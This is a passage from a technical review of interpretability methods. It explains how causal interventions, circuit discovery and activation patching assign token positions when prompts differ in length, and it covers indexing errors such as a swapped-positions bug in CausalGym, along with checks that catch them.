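The position of this intervention depends on the tokens in the prompt when the network runs. The long question therefore receives the value at position 29, whether we change the prompt before or after applying the intervention. Applying J_v and then J_w has the same effect as applying J_w alone. Geiger and colleagues require both properties of well-behaved interventions: interventions on different variables commute, and a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first.

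The translated network needs the same correction, so its rules must choose the swap based on the current tokens rather than the defaults. The corrected network no longer matches the formula above, but it meets the paper's broader condition for an exact transformation. For every prompt and every value v, intervening and then recoding gives the same state as recoding and then intervening on slot 1. A causal model can then be a constructive abstraction of the recoded network. DAS results have the same form because they concern a network after a rotation. Experiments are still needed to test whether the abstraction holds for a real model.

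A location function must return a position for every input the theory considers, even one like "A box is purple", for which no position is correct. Such inputs need a default position or must be excluded. Two variables in the same layer must also use different tokens or separate subspaces on every prompt so that their cells don't overlap.

Interventions on single tokens are also harder to interpret when the rule is answer-based. Replacing "brown" with "black" in the short question while holding X at some value v changes only the text in the causal model, but in the network it also moves v from position 23 to position 17. Any change in the output could then come from the new word or from the new site. With a layout-based rule, replacing a word with another of the same token length doesn't move the site.

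### A position as a place and as a value

So far, "position" has meant a variable's location, but a position can also be a variable's value. In Mueller and colleagues' causal model for multiple choice, an ordering variable records the correct answer's place in the list as a number from 1 to 4. A second variable, the answer token, is set to the letter at that place.

When the site is the last token, its position and the variable's value can change separately. If the short question asks about the black box instead of the brown box, the ordering variable changes from 4 to 2 while its site stays at position 27. Replacing the short question about the brown box with the long one moves the site from position 27 to 33 and leaves the value at 4.

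The ordering variable's location and its value are easier to confuse when the site is the correct choice's letter. That letter is at position 11 + 3 × (value of the ordering variable) in the short question and 17 + 3 × (value) in the long one, so anyone who knows the question's length can work out the value from the letter's position alone.

To test whether the network represents the ordering separately from the letter, Mueller and colleagues use some source prompts that change both the answer's place in the list and the letters that label the choices. Take the short question about the brown box as the base, with normal answer D. For the source, take the black box with its choices labelled Q, F, M and T, so that the answer is F. (The letters are made up for this example.) The possible interventions have different predicted outputs:

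| Intervention | Predicted output on the base |
|---|---|
| None, or one without any effect | D |
| Ordering variable set to 2 | B |
| Answer token set to F | F |

An output of B means that the intervention transferred "second in the list" and the network then looked up the second letter of the base. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS could separate the two variables in many layers. The base's own tokens still determine the write position during this intervention. If the site is the correct letter, the intervention writes the value at D, in position 23, even though an ordering of 2 would correspond to the letter at position 17.

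Their causal model for sentences with a repeated name has a variable of the same kind. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the subject is John, and the correct completion is Mary. One variable records which name is the subject, and another records whether the subject comes first or second in the opening pair. Reordering the names gives all four combinations of these variables' values.

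| Opening pair | Name before "gave" | Subject | Subject's place in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | John | John | second |
| John and Mary | John | John | first |
| John and Mary | Mary | Mary | second |
| Mary and John | Mary | Mary | first |

The causal model predicts how much higher the network scores the correct name than the subject. It compares the two variables with the text and reverses the contribution of any variable that doesn't match. Normally both variables help lower the subject's score. If an intervention sets the subject's place to "first" in a sentence where it is second, that variable should instead lower the score of the other name. Since the other name is the correct completion, the gap shrinks.

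The sites for these variables are in the outputs of four attention heads in GPT-2 small. When Mueller and colleagues aligned the variables with whole heads, they got the best match by assigning the subject's position to three heads and its name to the fourth. These heads act at the last token, which is position 14 in all four sentences, so a fixed alignment is enough here even though one of the variables describes a position.

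Within this template, though, "first" always means position 2 and "second" always means position 4, so an interchange between these sentences cannot show whether the heads carry the subject's order in the pair or its position index. A longer opening would separate the two. In "Late last night John and Mary went to the store, and John gave an apple to", John is first in the pair but at position 4. If the heads carry the order, copying their output from this sentence into the original should change "second" to "first". If they carry the index, nothing should change, because John is at position 4 in both sentences. The longer sentence has 17 tokens, so the output has to be copied from its position 17 to position 14 in the original.

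## Variables that cover a span of several tokens

A location function can also return several positions at once. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", which a model should complete with two digits that make a later year. "Black Plague" can fill the same role as "war", but it takes two tokens (again counting each word as one). The event is then at positions 2 and 3 instead of 2, and every later token moves one position to the right.

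A rule that picks the last token of the event's name would return index 2 for "war" and index 3 for "Black Plague", but it leaves out the vector at "Black". The alternative is to treat the whole **span**, a run of consecutive tokens with one role, as a unit.

Haklay and colleagues developed this idea for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that reproduces the network's behaviour on one task. To find one, researchers represent the network as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, MLPs, input embeddings and output scores. An edge connects two nodes when one takes the other's output as input, and the circuit consists of the edges that affect the answer most. This method has no causal model and no variable like the carry, but it has the same problem with positions. To measure an edge over hundreds of prompts, researchers have to decide which tokens correspond across the prompts.

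### Adding up scores across positions

The effect of an edge is the change in some measure M of the answer when that edge alone takes its value from another prompt. M could be how much higher the network scores the right name than the wrong one. Testing every edge this way is expensive. On sentences with a repeated name, the graph of GPT-2 small has about 593,000 edges per prompt, and that of Llama-3 8B about 26 million. Edge attribution patching, an existing method, therefore approximates the effect of an edge e from component u to component v as

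g(e) ≈ (z\*\_u − z\_u) · ∇\_v M

Here z\_u is the output of u on the original prompt, and z\*\_u is its output on the other prompt. The gradient ∇\_v M measures how strongly M responds to a small change in v's input.

A common workaround for the problem of positions is to sum each edge's scores over all tokens, so that the edge is in the circuit either at every position or at none. Haklay and colleagues point out two ways this can go wrong and illustrate both with small numbers. Suppose the prompt has two positions and the graph has three edges.

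| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | −10 | 12 | 2 |

Edge A has by far the largest effect at each position, but its two scores cancel and it comes last. The second problem, overestimation, can occur even when all scores are positive:

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
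| C | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Edge A has the largest single effect, but B and C overtake it because they have moderate effects at both positions.

To test how much cancellation matters in practice, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small in two ways, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The first ranking summed absolute scores over all positions and prompts, so nothing could cancel. The second summed signed scores over the positions of each prompt before taking absolute values. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. As a control, they applied the same method to different subsets of the data, and those rankings disagreed on only 3.9%, so sampling noise explains little of the difference.

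To measure overestimation, they compared the ranking by absolute sums with a ranking by each edge's largest absolute score in a prompt. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% in the control. The 17.5% figure is harder to interpret, because an edge with a moderate effect at many positions may matter more in total than an edge with one large effect. The comparison therefore shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of summary, not how often the sum is wrong.

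Their own method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), keeps a separate score for each position. It also scores the attention edges that run from one token to a later one. For each such edge, it changes either the value vector, which holds the information the earlier token supplies, or one of the key and query vectors, which together determine how much weight that information gets. It then recomputes the head's output and multiplies the change in output by the gradient at that output.

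Circuits built from different rankings may still compute the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models and found that circuits with different edges were largely interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, a core of shared edges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper did not test for differences between token positions, but its result is a good reason to judge a circuit by running it.

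Haklay and colleagues first compared circuits that separate token positions with circuits that don't on the Greater-Than task, which uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". The circuits with separate positions were as faithful to GPT-2 small as the others, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this advantage follows from the definitions, since a circuit without positions must include an edge at every token even if the network needs it at only one. Still, the result means that most of these copies of edges across tokens were unnecessary.

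### One position for each span

In the Greater-Than dataset, all events have the same number of tokens, as do all years, so the researchers could average the scores index by index. ("Black Plague" is an illustration and does not fit that dataset.) For prompts of varying length, they introduced the **schema**, an ordered list of spans that all prompts in a dataset share. Their hand-written schema for the repeated-name sentences has nine spans, including one for each name and longer ones for phrases like "to the store,".

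1. Divide each prompt into the schema's spans, so that every token belongs to exactly one.
2. Build an abstract computation graph with one position per span. With k spans, it has the same structure as the network's graph for a prompt of k tokens.
3. Score the edges between actual tokens in each prompt, using PEAP.
4. For each abstract edge, add up the scores of the actual edges that it stands for, and average the sums over the dataset.
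5. Choose a circuit in the abstract graph. Start from the output at the final position and repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit. At the end, remove any node that has no path from the input.
6. Translate the circuit back into actual edges for each prompt, replace the values of all other edges, and compare the output with the full network's.

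The translation in both directions depends on one mapping. Let e be an abstract edge from component u at span s₁ to component v at span s₂. In prompt x, with graph G\_x, it stands for the edges

f\_x(e) = { (u\_i, v\_j) in G\_x : i ∈ s₁, j ∈ s₂ }

where i and j are token positions. If D is the set of prompts and g\_x gives the scores in prompt x, the score of the abstract edge is

g\_S(e) = (1/|D|) · Σ\_{x ∈ D} Σ\_{e′ ∈ f\_x(e)} g\_x(e′)

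An abstract attention edge from the event to the last token stands for one actual edge when the event is "war" and two when it is "Black Plague". With invented scores of 0.6 at "war", 0.2 at "Black" and 0.6 at "Plague", the sums for the two prompts are 0.6 and 0.8, so the abstract edge scores their mean, 0.7. If the circuit includes the abstract edge, step 6 keeps one actual edge in the first prompt and two in the second. Circuit size therefore varies between prompts, and Haklay and colleagues report the average.

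Scores can still cancel within a span, because the inner sum keeps their signs. If "Black" scored 0.5 and "Plague" −0.5, the sum would be zero, and the edge could drop out of the circuit although it matters at both tokens. Scores from different prompts can cancel in the same way when they are averaged. A schema only prevents cancellation between spans, so the circuit depends heavily on where the span boundaries are.

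### Schemas written by a language model

Writing a schema by hand requires knowledge of both the task and the network, and the schema must then be applied to every prompt. Haklay and colleagues used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write and apply the schema. The model wrote one schema for each of three groups of five prompts, then merged the three into one. If it could not apply the merged schema to at least 80% of these 15 prompts, the process started again.

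The researchers checked each division for validity and correctness. A division is valid if the spans appear in the right order and every token belongs to exactly one span. It is correct to the extent that its span labels match those of a person applying the same schema. The researchers used the best of three runs for each setting. In those runs, 92% to 100% of divisions were valid, and average correctness was 82% to 100%. In one of the discarded runs, only 48% of divisions were valid. GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B never met the researchers' threshold.

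In a second version, Claude also saw which tokens had the most influence on the network under study. The researchers multiplied each token's embedding by the gradient of M, converted the results into shares that add up to 1, and marked every token with an above-average share. Claude had to give a separate span to each token marked in many prompts.

The start year in the Greater-Than task shows why the marks can help. Claude put all four digits into one span without the marks, but with them it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema does. Circuits from the undivided year were less faithful at small sizes, although they did better at larger ones. The small circuits were probably less faithful because the digits "41" in "1741" determine which endings are valid. A small circuit may need an edge at "41" and not at "17", but a joint span forces it to include both.

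The main experiments covered three tasks. Greater-Than could be tested only on GPT-2 small, because Llama-3's tokenizer splits a year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, and the model then fails the task completely. The third task, Winobias, tests for gender bias. In one prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model must name who "she" refers to. The right answer is "doctor", but "nurse" fits the stereotype. Faithfulness was measured by whether the circuit and the full network predict the same token. In all four combinations of task and model, circuits based on schemas reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits without positions. The table compares the human schemas with those Claude wrote using the marked tokens.

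| Task | Model | Claude's schema compared with the human one |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | No significant difference |
| Repeated name | GPT-2 small | Close match |
| Repeated name | Llama-3 8B | Slightly better in the main results, no significant difference over all runs |
| Winobias | Llama-3 8B | Comparable in the main results, somewhat worse over all runs |

So a language model can do most of this work, at least for sentences generated from templates. The evaluation left out the roughly 10% of prompts that could not be divided validly in every run. That share would probably be larger for a harder dataset.

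For Winobias, Haklay and colleagues used only prompts on which Llama-3 gives the biased answer, but small circuits often gave the correct one. The biased answer became more common as the circuits grew. The researchers suggest that some components support both answers at once, but leave the question open.

### Last token, every token or a pooled vector

A schema finds the tokens that belong to a role, but an interchange intervention also needs a rule for what to copy from the source span and what to change in the base span. There are three main options.

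The simplest option is to intervene on the span's last token. This assumes that the last token's vector has collected the information from the earlier ones, and that later layers use it from there. *SharedSAE* (2026) states the first assumption. To compare four language models with different tokenizers, it matches stretches of text and keeps each model's activation at the last token, "where self-attention has summarized the matched text". *TokAlign++* (2026), which matches tokens between the vocabularies of different models, also got better results from the last token's vector than from an average or a maximum. Neither use involves an intervention, so they support only the first assumption. The second can fail if attention heads in later layers read an earlier token, such as "Black", directly. Mo and colleagues found that for drug names, the second-to-last token also had an effect. Some variables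 are spread over a whole span.

Intervening on every token in the span avoids having to choose among them, but it assumes that each token in the source's span has a counterpart in the base's. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses five-word sentence beginnings and patches every token except the start marker and the last one. It pairs two prompts only if all five words end at the same token positions in both. "War" and "Black Plague" would fail this condition. Even when the tokens match, a successful intervention only shows that the information is somewhere in the span, and it could all be in one vector.

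The third option is to pool the span's vectors into one, for instance by averaging them, and intervene on the result. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, a DAS study of 15 languages. In their number-agreement task, the model has to continue "The man near the cabinet" with "is" and "The men near the cabinet" with "are". The first noun phrase is "L'uomo" or "Gli uomini" in Italian and a single word in Russian, so the number of tokens varies considerably. For each template position and layer, they trained a single direction in one language and tested it in the others.

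Across four models and three grammatical tasks, the directions worked significantly better in other languages than in control tests with unrelated words or a different construction. Interventions on pooled spans can therefore work, though these results do not show that they work better than interventions on the last token.

Boguraev and colleagues don't specify how they pool the vectors, or how a change to the pooled vector reaches the individual tokens. One natural version uses averages. Let b₁ to bₙ be the vectors in the base's span, with average b̄, and let s̄ be the average over the source's span, which may have a different length. Then change every vector in the base's span by the same amount:

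new bᵢ = bᵢ + P(s̄ − b̄)

The new average is b̄ + P(s̄ − b̄), which is the ordinary DAS update applied to the averages, and the differences between the tokens' vectors stay the same. For a span of a given length, this is equivalent to changing coordinates to the vectors' average and their deviations from it, then intervening only on the average.

Whether this intervention is right depends on how the network stores the variable. Suppose P projects onto one direction, and a source containing "war" has the value 8 along it. The base contains "Black Plague", and each pair of numbers below gives the values at its two tokens.

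| Where the network stores the value | Base | Correct result | Last token only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the last token | (0, 2) | (0, 8) | (0, 8) | (7, 9) |
| At both tokens | (2, 2) | (8, 8) | (2, 8) | (8, 8) |

In the first row, averaging writes too large a value at "Plague" and a 7 at "Black", where the network stores nothing. If base and source were exchanged, the source's values (0, 8) would average to 4, and "war" would receive only half of the intended value. Adding the vectors instead of averaging would transfer the full 8 in that case, but if both tokens stored an 8, the sum would be 16.

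A pooled span can therefore have low IIA because the paired spans differ in length, even when the network encodes the variable there. Scoring the pairs whose spans have equal length separately can test for this. If IIA is low only for the unequal pairs, the pooling rule is the likely cause.

### When the spans change order

A schema allows spans to vary in length, but they must appear in the same order in every prompt. Sentences with a repeated name break this rule. The name that the model should predict, Mary, comes before the first "John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" but after it in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Under the causal mask, information can pass from "Mary" to the first "John" in the first sentence, but only from the first "John" to "Mary" in the second. An abstract edge from the answer to the first mention of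 the repeated name would therefore correspond to no actual edge in the second sentence.

Haklay and colleagues therefore treated the two word orders as separate datasets, each with its own schema and circuit. They note that a single span for both names would allow one schema to cover both orders, but it would mix the signals from the two names, which the task requires the model to distinguish.

An interchange intervention on a single span is less restricted than a circuit, because it needs no edges between spans. A location function can return Mary's token wherever it appears. But word order still affects what that token's vector can contain, because the causal mask limits it to information from that token and earlier ones.

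Word order can also remove an intervention site from the prompt. One of the multilingual study's tasks concerns sentences like "I know what she saw". After "saw", the model should end this sentence, whereas "I know that she saw" still needs an object. The English verb comes before the prediction, so one can intervene on it. In the German equivalent, "Ich weiß, was sie sah", the verb comes at the end and is the word the model has to predict, so the prompt contains no verb token. Boguraev and colleagues left out the verb position for German and Dutch and compared it only across the other five languages in that task.

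In French, "que" and "il" contract to "qu'il", which can be one token although it fills two positions in the template. Boguraev and colleagues tested the interventions for both positions at that token. This is reasonable, but the two French scores then come from the same vector, so they can't show that the information is at one position and not the other.

Some spans are empty. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, aligned seven English constructions with one template of named slots. In one construction, the pair is "Actually, the boy the man liked" and "Actually, the man liked", and the slot for "the boy" is empty in the second sentence. Haklay and colleagues also accept empty spans when repeated attempts to divide an example into spans fail. An empty span contributes zero to a sum of scores, so it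 causes no problem there. But an interchange intervention copies a vector from the source's span to the base's span, so both spans must contain at least one token.

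## Copying activations between prompts of different length

For each pair of prompts, let r be the position read in the source and w the position written in the base. Most code stores these as two lists of integers, with nothing to mark which prompt each index belongs to. If a programmer swaps the lists, the code reads the source's vector at w and writes it into the base at r. When r and w are equal for every pair, as in a fixed alignment, this gives the same results as the correct code. Tests on prompts from a single-length template therefore can't reveal the mistake, which has an effect only when the variable's token has different indices in the two prompts.

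To keep pairs of unequal length in the test, researchers need a rule that matches each write position with a read position.

### Matching one token by role or from the end

An intervention on a single token requires matching only one position between the prompts. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a phrase that fixes the year. At each layer, the intervention copies the vector at the subject's last token from the source prompt to the same token in the base prompt. In all four models, this raised the score of the answer for the source's year and lowered that of the answer for the base's year, while the scores for other years' answers changed little. Because of the causal mask, the copy can only have an effect if the year comes before the subject. The subject's position therefore shifts when one year phrase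 has more tokens than the other, but matching by role still pairs the correct tokens.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) matches positions from the end of the prompt. It replaces the last token's vector in the base with the last token's vector from a source that states a constraint explicitly. As a control, the study uses two versions of the base, one in which the constraint is active and one without it. The intervention counts as specific only if it shifts the log-probability gap between the correct answer and a tempting shortcut by more than 1 nat (a factor of about 2.7 in the odds) in the active version and by no more than 1 nat in the other. A copy that merely disrupted the run, for instance because the vector came from a prompt of a different length, would probably affect both versions.

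### Padding, truncation and interpolation

Some interventions replace a whole layer, or the output of one component, at every token of the prompt, so each base token must be matched with a source token. In a made-up example, the base is "The Black Plague lasted from 1347 to 13" and the source is "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", again counting each word or number as one token. The table shows which source token each of three methods copies into each base token. Interpolation here uses only the first and last tokens as markers.

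| Base token | Truncation | Padding each segment | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The (1) | The | The | The |
| Black (2) | war | padding | war |
| Plague (3) | lasted | war | lasted |
| lasted (4) | from | lasted | from |
| from (5) | 1453 | from | from |
| 1347 (6) | to | 1453 | 1453 |
| to (7) | 14 | to | to |
| 13 (8) | none | 14 | 14 |

Padding matches every word correctly in this example, but it changes the source prompt. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used padding in *From Reasoning to Answer*, a study of three small reasoning models. They asked each model questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and then the same question about a hexagon. The model wrote its own reasoning for each question, so the two texts usually had different lengths. They gave the reasoning and the answer standard closing phrases, then added padding tokens at the left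 of each segment until the segments had equal lengths. Padding on the left lines up the ends of the segments. In the table, it pairs "war" with "Plague", whereas padding on the right would pair "war" with "Black".

Padding inside a prompt comes before other tokens, unlike padding after the end. It adds content that the model did not write if later tokens can attend to it, and even when the code masks it out, it can still push later tokens to higher position numbers.

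Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment can change the predicted answer. To control for this, they discarded samples in which the scores of the two candidate answers differed by more than 5 after alignment. As described, this rule is a poor test for a changed answer. It would keep a prompt whose difference went from 3 to −3, even though the answer had flipped, and discard a prompt whose difference stayed at 6. They may have meant the change in the difference. Comparing the model's answer before and after padding, with no intervention, would test for the problem directly.

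Truncation leaves the prompts alone and pairs tokens by index until the shorter prompt ends. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes a software library for interpreting reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The library can copy the output of an attention or MLP component from one response to another. If the source has S tokens and the base has B, then with m = min(S, B) it sets

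patched(t) = source(t) for t = 1, …, m

and leaves any later tokens of the base unchanged. Nadaf calls positions 1 to m the "shared prefix" and considers this the right treatment for two responses to the same question. But the two texts are identical only up to the end of the question. Up to that point the causal mask makes the activations identical too, so copying them changes nothing. The whole effect comes from the responses, where the code pairs the tenth token of one with the tenth token of the other, whatever those tokens do.

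Suppose the question has 20 tokens, the preferred response 30 and the other response 12. The full sequences have 50 and 32 tokens, so the code copies positions 1 to 32. If the longer sequence is the base, its last token keeps its own activations. If the shorter one is the base, its last token receives activations from the middle of the longer response. This matters because a reward model computes its score from the last token.

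The choice of copied positions may even affect the library's main empirical result. Nadaf compared each component's direct contribution to the score with the effect of patching it from the rejected response into the preferred one. For a helpfulness pair, the last layer's MLP made the largest direct contribution, 5.60 units, but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. Patching the first layer's MLP had the largest effect, 30.31. Nadaf attributes the late MLPs' small effect to other components compensating for the change. A simpler possible explanation is that the preferred response was longer, so its last token lay outside the copied range. No attention follows the last MLP, so patching it only at earlier positions could not change the score. Responses of equal length would help to decide between the two explanations.

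Interpolation stretches or compresses one prompt to fit the other. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used it to study how a model chooses between earlier and later rewards. Their prompts have several sections, and the markers of these sections serve as fixed points. Suppose two neighbouring markers are at a₁ and a₂ in the source and at b₁ and b₂ in the base. A write position w between them gets the read position

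r = a₁ + (w − b₁) · (a₂ − a₁) / (b₂ − b₁)

rounded to a whole number. In the table, the markers are at 1 and 7 in the source and at 1 and 8 in the base. For "Plague", r = 1 + 2 · 6/7 ≈ 2.7, which rounds to 3, the position of "lasted". The formula assumes that extra tokens are spread evenly over the section, but here the whole extra token is in the event's name. A further marker at "lasted" would fix every error in this example. If every phrase had a marker, the result would come close to a schema.

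No choice of markers helps when a section is missing from one prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues include prompts that state a time horizon, such as one year, and prompts that leave it out. If only the base has the horizon section, that section's tokens have no counterparts in the source. Treating the section as having length zero in the source makes a₁ and a₂ equal, so every token in it receives the same vector. Interpolating across it from more distant markers fills it with vectors from neighbouring sections. Both methods overwrite the horizon with unrelated activations, and a large effect could simply reflect that damage. Leaving unmatched tokens unchanged at least makes it visible that they have no counterparts.

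Patching and linear probes, which don't involve copying activations between prompts, both support the study's main finding that the choice depends mostly on layers 17 to 35 of the model. Errors in the interpolation would weaken a claim about a particular token more than this claim about a broad range of layers.

### What a vector keeps of its old position

Even when the source and target tokens are matched correctly, the copied vector may contain information about the source token's index. The amount depends on how the model represents position.

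GPT-2 and BERT use **absolute position embeddings**. Before the first layer, the model adds a learned vector p(t), which depends only on the index t, to the embedding of each token:

h(0, t) = e(token) + p(t)

Copying a vector from position 3 in the source to position 7 in the base at this stage also copies the position embedding p(3). The base run then has two vectors marked as position 3 and none marked as position 7. An attention head at position 8 that attends to the previous token by matching p(7) may therefore fail to attend to the copied vector. Later layers transform these vectors, so the size of the problem there is hard to predict.

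Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia use **rotary position embeddings**, which add nothing to the residual stream. When a layer computes attention, it rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's index. (The query belongs to the token that receives information, and the key to the token that may supply it.) If R(t) is the rotation for index t, the score between a query q at position i and a key k at position j is

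(R(i)q) · (R(j)k) = q · R(j − i)k

so the index enters only through the distance between the tokens. An intervention on the residual stream happens before this rotation. A vector copied from position 3 to position 7 gets the rotation for 7, and a query at position 9 correctly treats it as two tokens away. Copying a key after its rotation is different, because the key keeps the rotation for position 3, and the same query treats it as six tokens away. The code should copy the key before the rotation or rotate it by another R(4).

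The residual stream still contains some positional information in models with rotary embeddings. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the first t tokens gives each a weight of 1/t, so the start marker contributes less to its output as t grows. The output therefore depends on the token's position, and later layers could use that dependence.

For DAS, a rough calculation shows when the old index matters. Suppose a vector is approximately the sum of a part c that depends on content and a part p that depends on position. The change that the intervention makes is then

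P(c_source − c_base) + P(p(r) − p(w))

Copying the whole vector always includes the second term in full. A learned subspace can avoid it by being orthogonal to the directions in which p varies. But if r = w in every training pair, the second term is zero for any subspace, so training doesn't steer DAS away from those directions. A subspace that scores well on prompts of one shape can then fail on longer prompts because it copies positional information along with the variable, even if the network encodes the variable the same way at both positions. If training also includes pairs with different indices, the loss can reflect this error.

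### Swapped positions in CausalGym

CausalGym (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) is a benchmark of 29 tasks that ranks methods for finding linguistic features in the Pythia family of open models. Each sentence consists of regions, such as the subject, and an intervention should act at the region's last token. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that the released code swaps the base and source positions when it passes them to its interventions.

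The following pair is made up in the style of the benchmark's number-agreement tasks. The base is "The pilot near the station", which calls for a verb like "is". The source is "The taxi drivers near the station", which calls for "are". Counting each word as one token, the base has five tokens and the source has six.

| Region | Source: correct token | Source: token read after the swap | Base: correct token | Base: token read after the swap |
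|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "the" | The (1) | The (1) | The (1) | The (1) |
| Subject noun | drivers (3) | taxi (2) | pilot (2) | near (3) |
| Preposition | near (4) | drivers (3) | near (3) | the (4) |
| Second "the" | the (5) | near (4) | the (4) | station (5) |
| Last noun | station (6) | the (5) | station (5) | padding (6) |

For the subject, the correct intervention takes the vector at "drivers", which can encode that the subject is plural, while the swapped code takes the vector at "taxi", which comes too early to do so. For the preposition, the swapped code takes the vector at "drivers", so in a map of the results by region, information from the noun would appear to come from the preposition. For the last noun, the base has no sixth token, so the code reads padding.

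When the pair is reversed, "The pilot near the station" is the source, and the code reads the subject one token too late, at "near", instead of too early. The vector at "near" can still contain the subject's number, because "near" comes after "pilot". CausalGym's data include each pair in both orders, so wherever the indices differ, the code reads some sources too early and others too late.

The swap makes no difference when both sentences have the same number of tokens up to the end of the region. This condition holds for ten tasks, all about negative polarity (words like "ever", which need a "no" or "not" earlier in the sentence) or filler–gap constructions. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that it fails for 12% to 100% of the training pairs in the other 19 tasks, depending on the task.

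The published results contained a hint of the error. The difference-of-means method, one of those ranked, averages the vectors of each class, for example singular and plural subjects, and intervenes along the line between the two averages. On the ten unaffected tasks, its median score was 0.96 to 1.00 times that of copying the whole vector, depending on the size of the model. On the 19 affected tasks, it was 0.54 to 0.71 times. But the two groups also test different grammar, so this comparison could not show that the code caused the gap.

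Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore ran the original code on five Pythia models, once as released and once with the positions in the right order. For three of the models, the released version reproduced the published scores to the second decimal on all 19 tasks, except for one weak method, which sometimes deviated. The weights at the published address for the two smallest models had since changed. On two unaffected tasks, which served as controls, the methods without random training gave identical results in both versions.

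Correcting the order raised the median for the difference of means from between 0.58 and 0.78 to between 0.96 and 0.98 times the score of whole-vector copying. Probes reached 0.96 to 1.00. Two methods that look for structure without using class labels, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, stayed low at 0.12 to 0.36, so the error does not explain their weak results. DAS, after retraining, still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-vector copying and beat every other method on all 19 tasks at each size. (Whether so large a lead is good evidence for DAS is a separate question, which Tanyel and Ayvaz also examine.)

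The top of the ranking stays the same after the correction, but the conclusion about simpler methods no longer holds. These methods had looked much worse than whole-vector copying on most tasks, largely because the code took vectors from the wrong tokens. The error probably affected them more because they fit their directions to collected vectors, while whole-vector copying involves no fitting. In the made-up pair, the average for singular subjects would include a vector from "near" instead of "pilot". Whole-vector copying still uses the same code, so these ratios don't show how much the absolute scores changed.

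Tanyel and Ayvaz write that they have informed CausalGym's authors, and they don't mention a reply.

### Checks before running the experiment

An intervention at the wrong token can still produce plausible numbers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found such a mistake in their own probing experiment. They had taken each vector from the last token of the formatted prompt, a line break that the chat format adds to every prompt. When they switched to the last token of the text describing the choice, the best probe's accuracy rose from about 93% to 99.2%, and the steering vector computed from the same activations became more than ten times as long. They call the earlier vector "essentially normalized noise", but few researchers would have suspected an error when the probe was 93% accurate.

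The following checks would catch most of the errors described in this section. All of them require prompt pairs in which the read and write positions differ.

1. **Print the tokens.** For a few pairs with a longer source and a few with a longer base, print the token at each index together with its neighbours. For the made-up CausalGym pair, the printout would show "taxi" and "near" where it should show "drivers" and "pilot". Positions that count from the end, or from before the start marker was added, also show up here.
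2. **Reject impossible indices.** Make the code stop if an index falls on padding or beyond the end of the prompt. This alone would have caught the last row of the CausalGym example, though not the others.
3. **Copy the final vector.** Take the last layer's vector at the source's last token and write it at the base's last token. Only a normalisation step and the conversion into word scores remain after this point, so the output must match the source's output up to rounding, whatever the two lengths. Tanyel and Ayvaz use this fact as an exact reference for measuring effects, and it also works as a test of the indexing.
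4. **Run the altered prompt without an intervention.** If the method adds padding or changes the wording, compare the model's answers before and after the change. Any difference at this stage comes from the preparation of the prompts.
5. **Copy the same value from another index.** Pair a base such as "17 + 25 =" with a longer wording of the same sum. The carry is identical, so the causal model predicts no change. If the output changes anyway, the intervention is transferring something besides the carry, perhaps information about position or wording.
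6. **Score pairs by the difference between r and w.** If accuracy is high when the difference is zero and falls as it grows, suspect the matching rule or positional information before concluding that the network lacks the variable.

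## Searching for the position and learning it from data

Correct indexing ensures that an intervention acts on the token the researcher chose, but the variable may be at another token. Researchers who are unsure of the position can test several and compare the scores, or train a second network to choose one for each prompt.

### Trying a few tokens in each layer

DAS needs a separate training run for every site. Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers, so testing all 27 tokens of the short question about the brown box would take 702 runs for a single variable. Mueller and colleagues therefore test only a few hand-picked tokens in their benchmark. They always test the last token. The other candidates include the correct choice's letter in multiple-choice questions, the second number in sums, and the last token of the city's name in questions about cities. With three candidates for the color questions and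 two for the other tasks, a search takes 52 to 96 runs for each variable and model.

In each layer, only the candidate with the highest IIA counts. The benchmark then has two summary scores:

mean score = (1/L) · Σ\_ℓ max\_t IIA(ℓ, t)

best score = max\_ℓ max\_t IIA(ℓ, t)

where L is the number of layers and t runs over the candidate positions.

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) repeated this search with random subspaces the same size as the DAS subspaces. The table gives mean scores in percent, with the best layer's score in brackets.

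| Variable | DAS, Gemma-2 2B | Random, Gemma-2 2B | DAS, Llama-3.1 8B | Random, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
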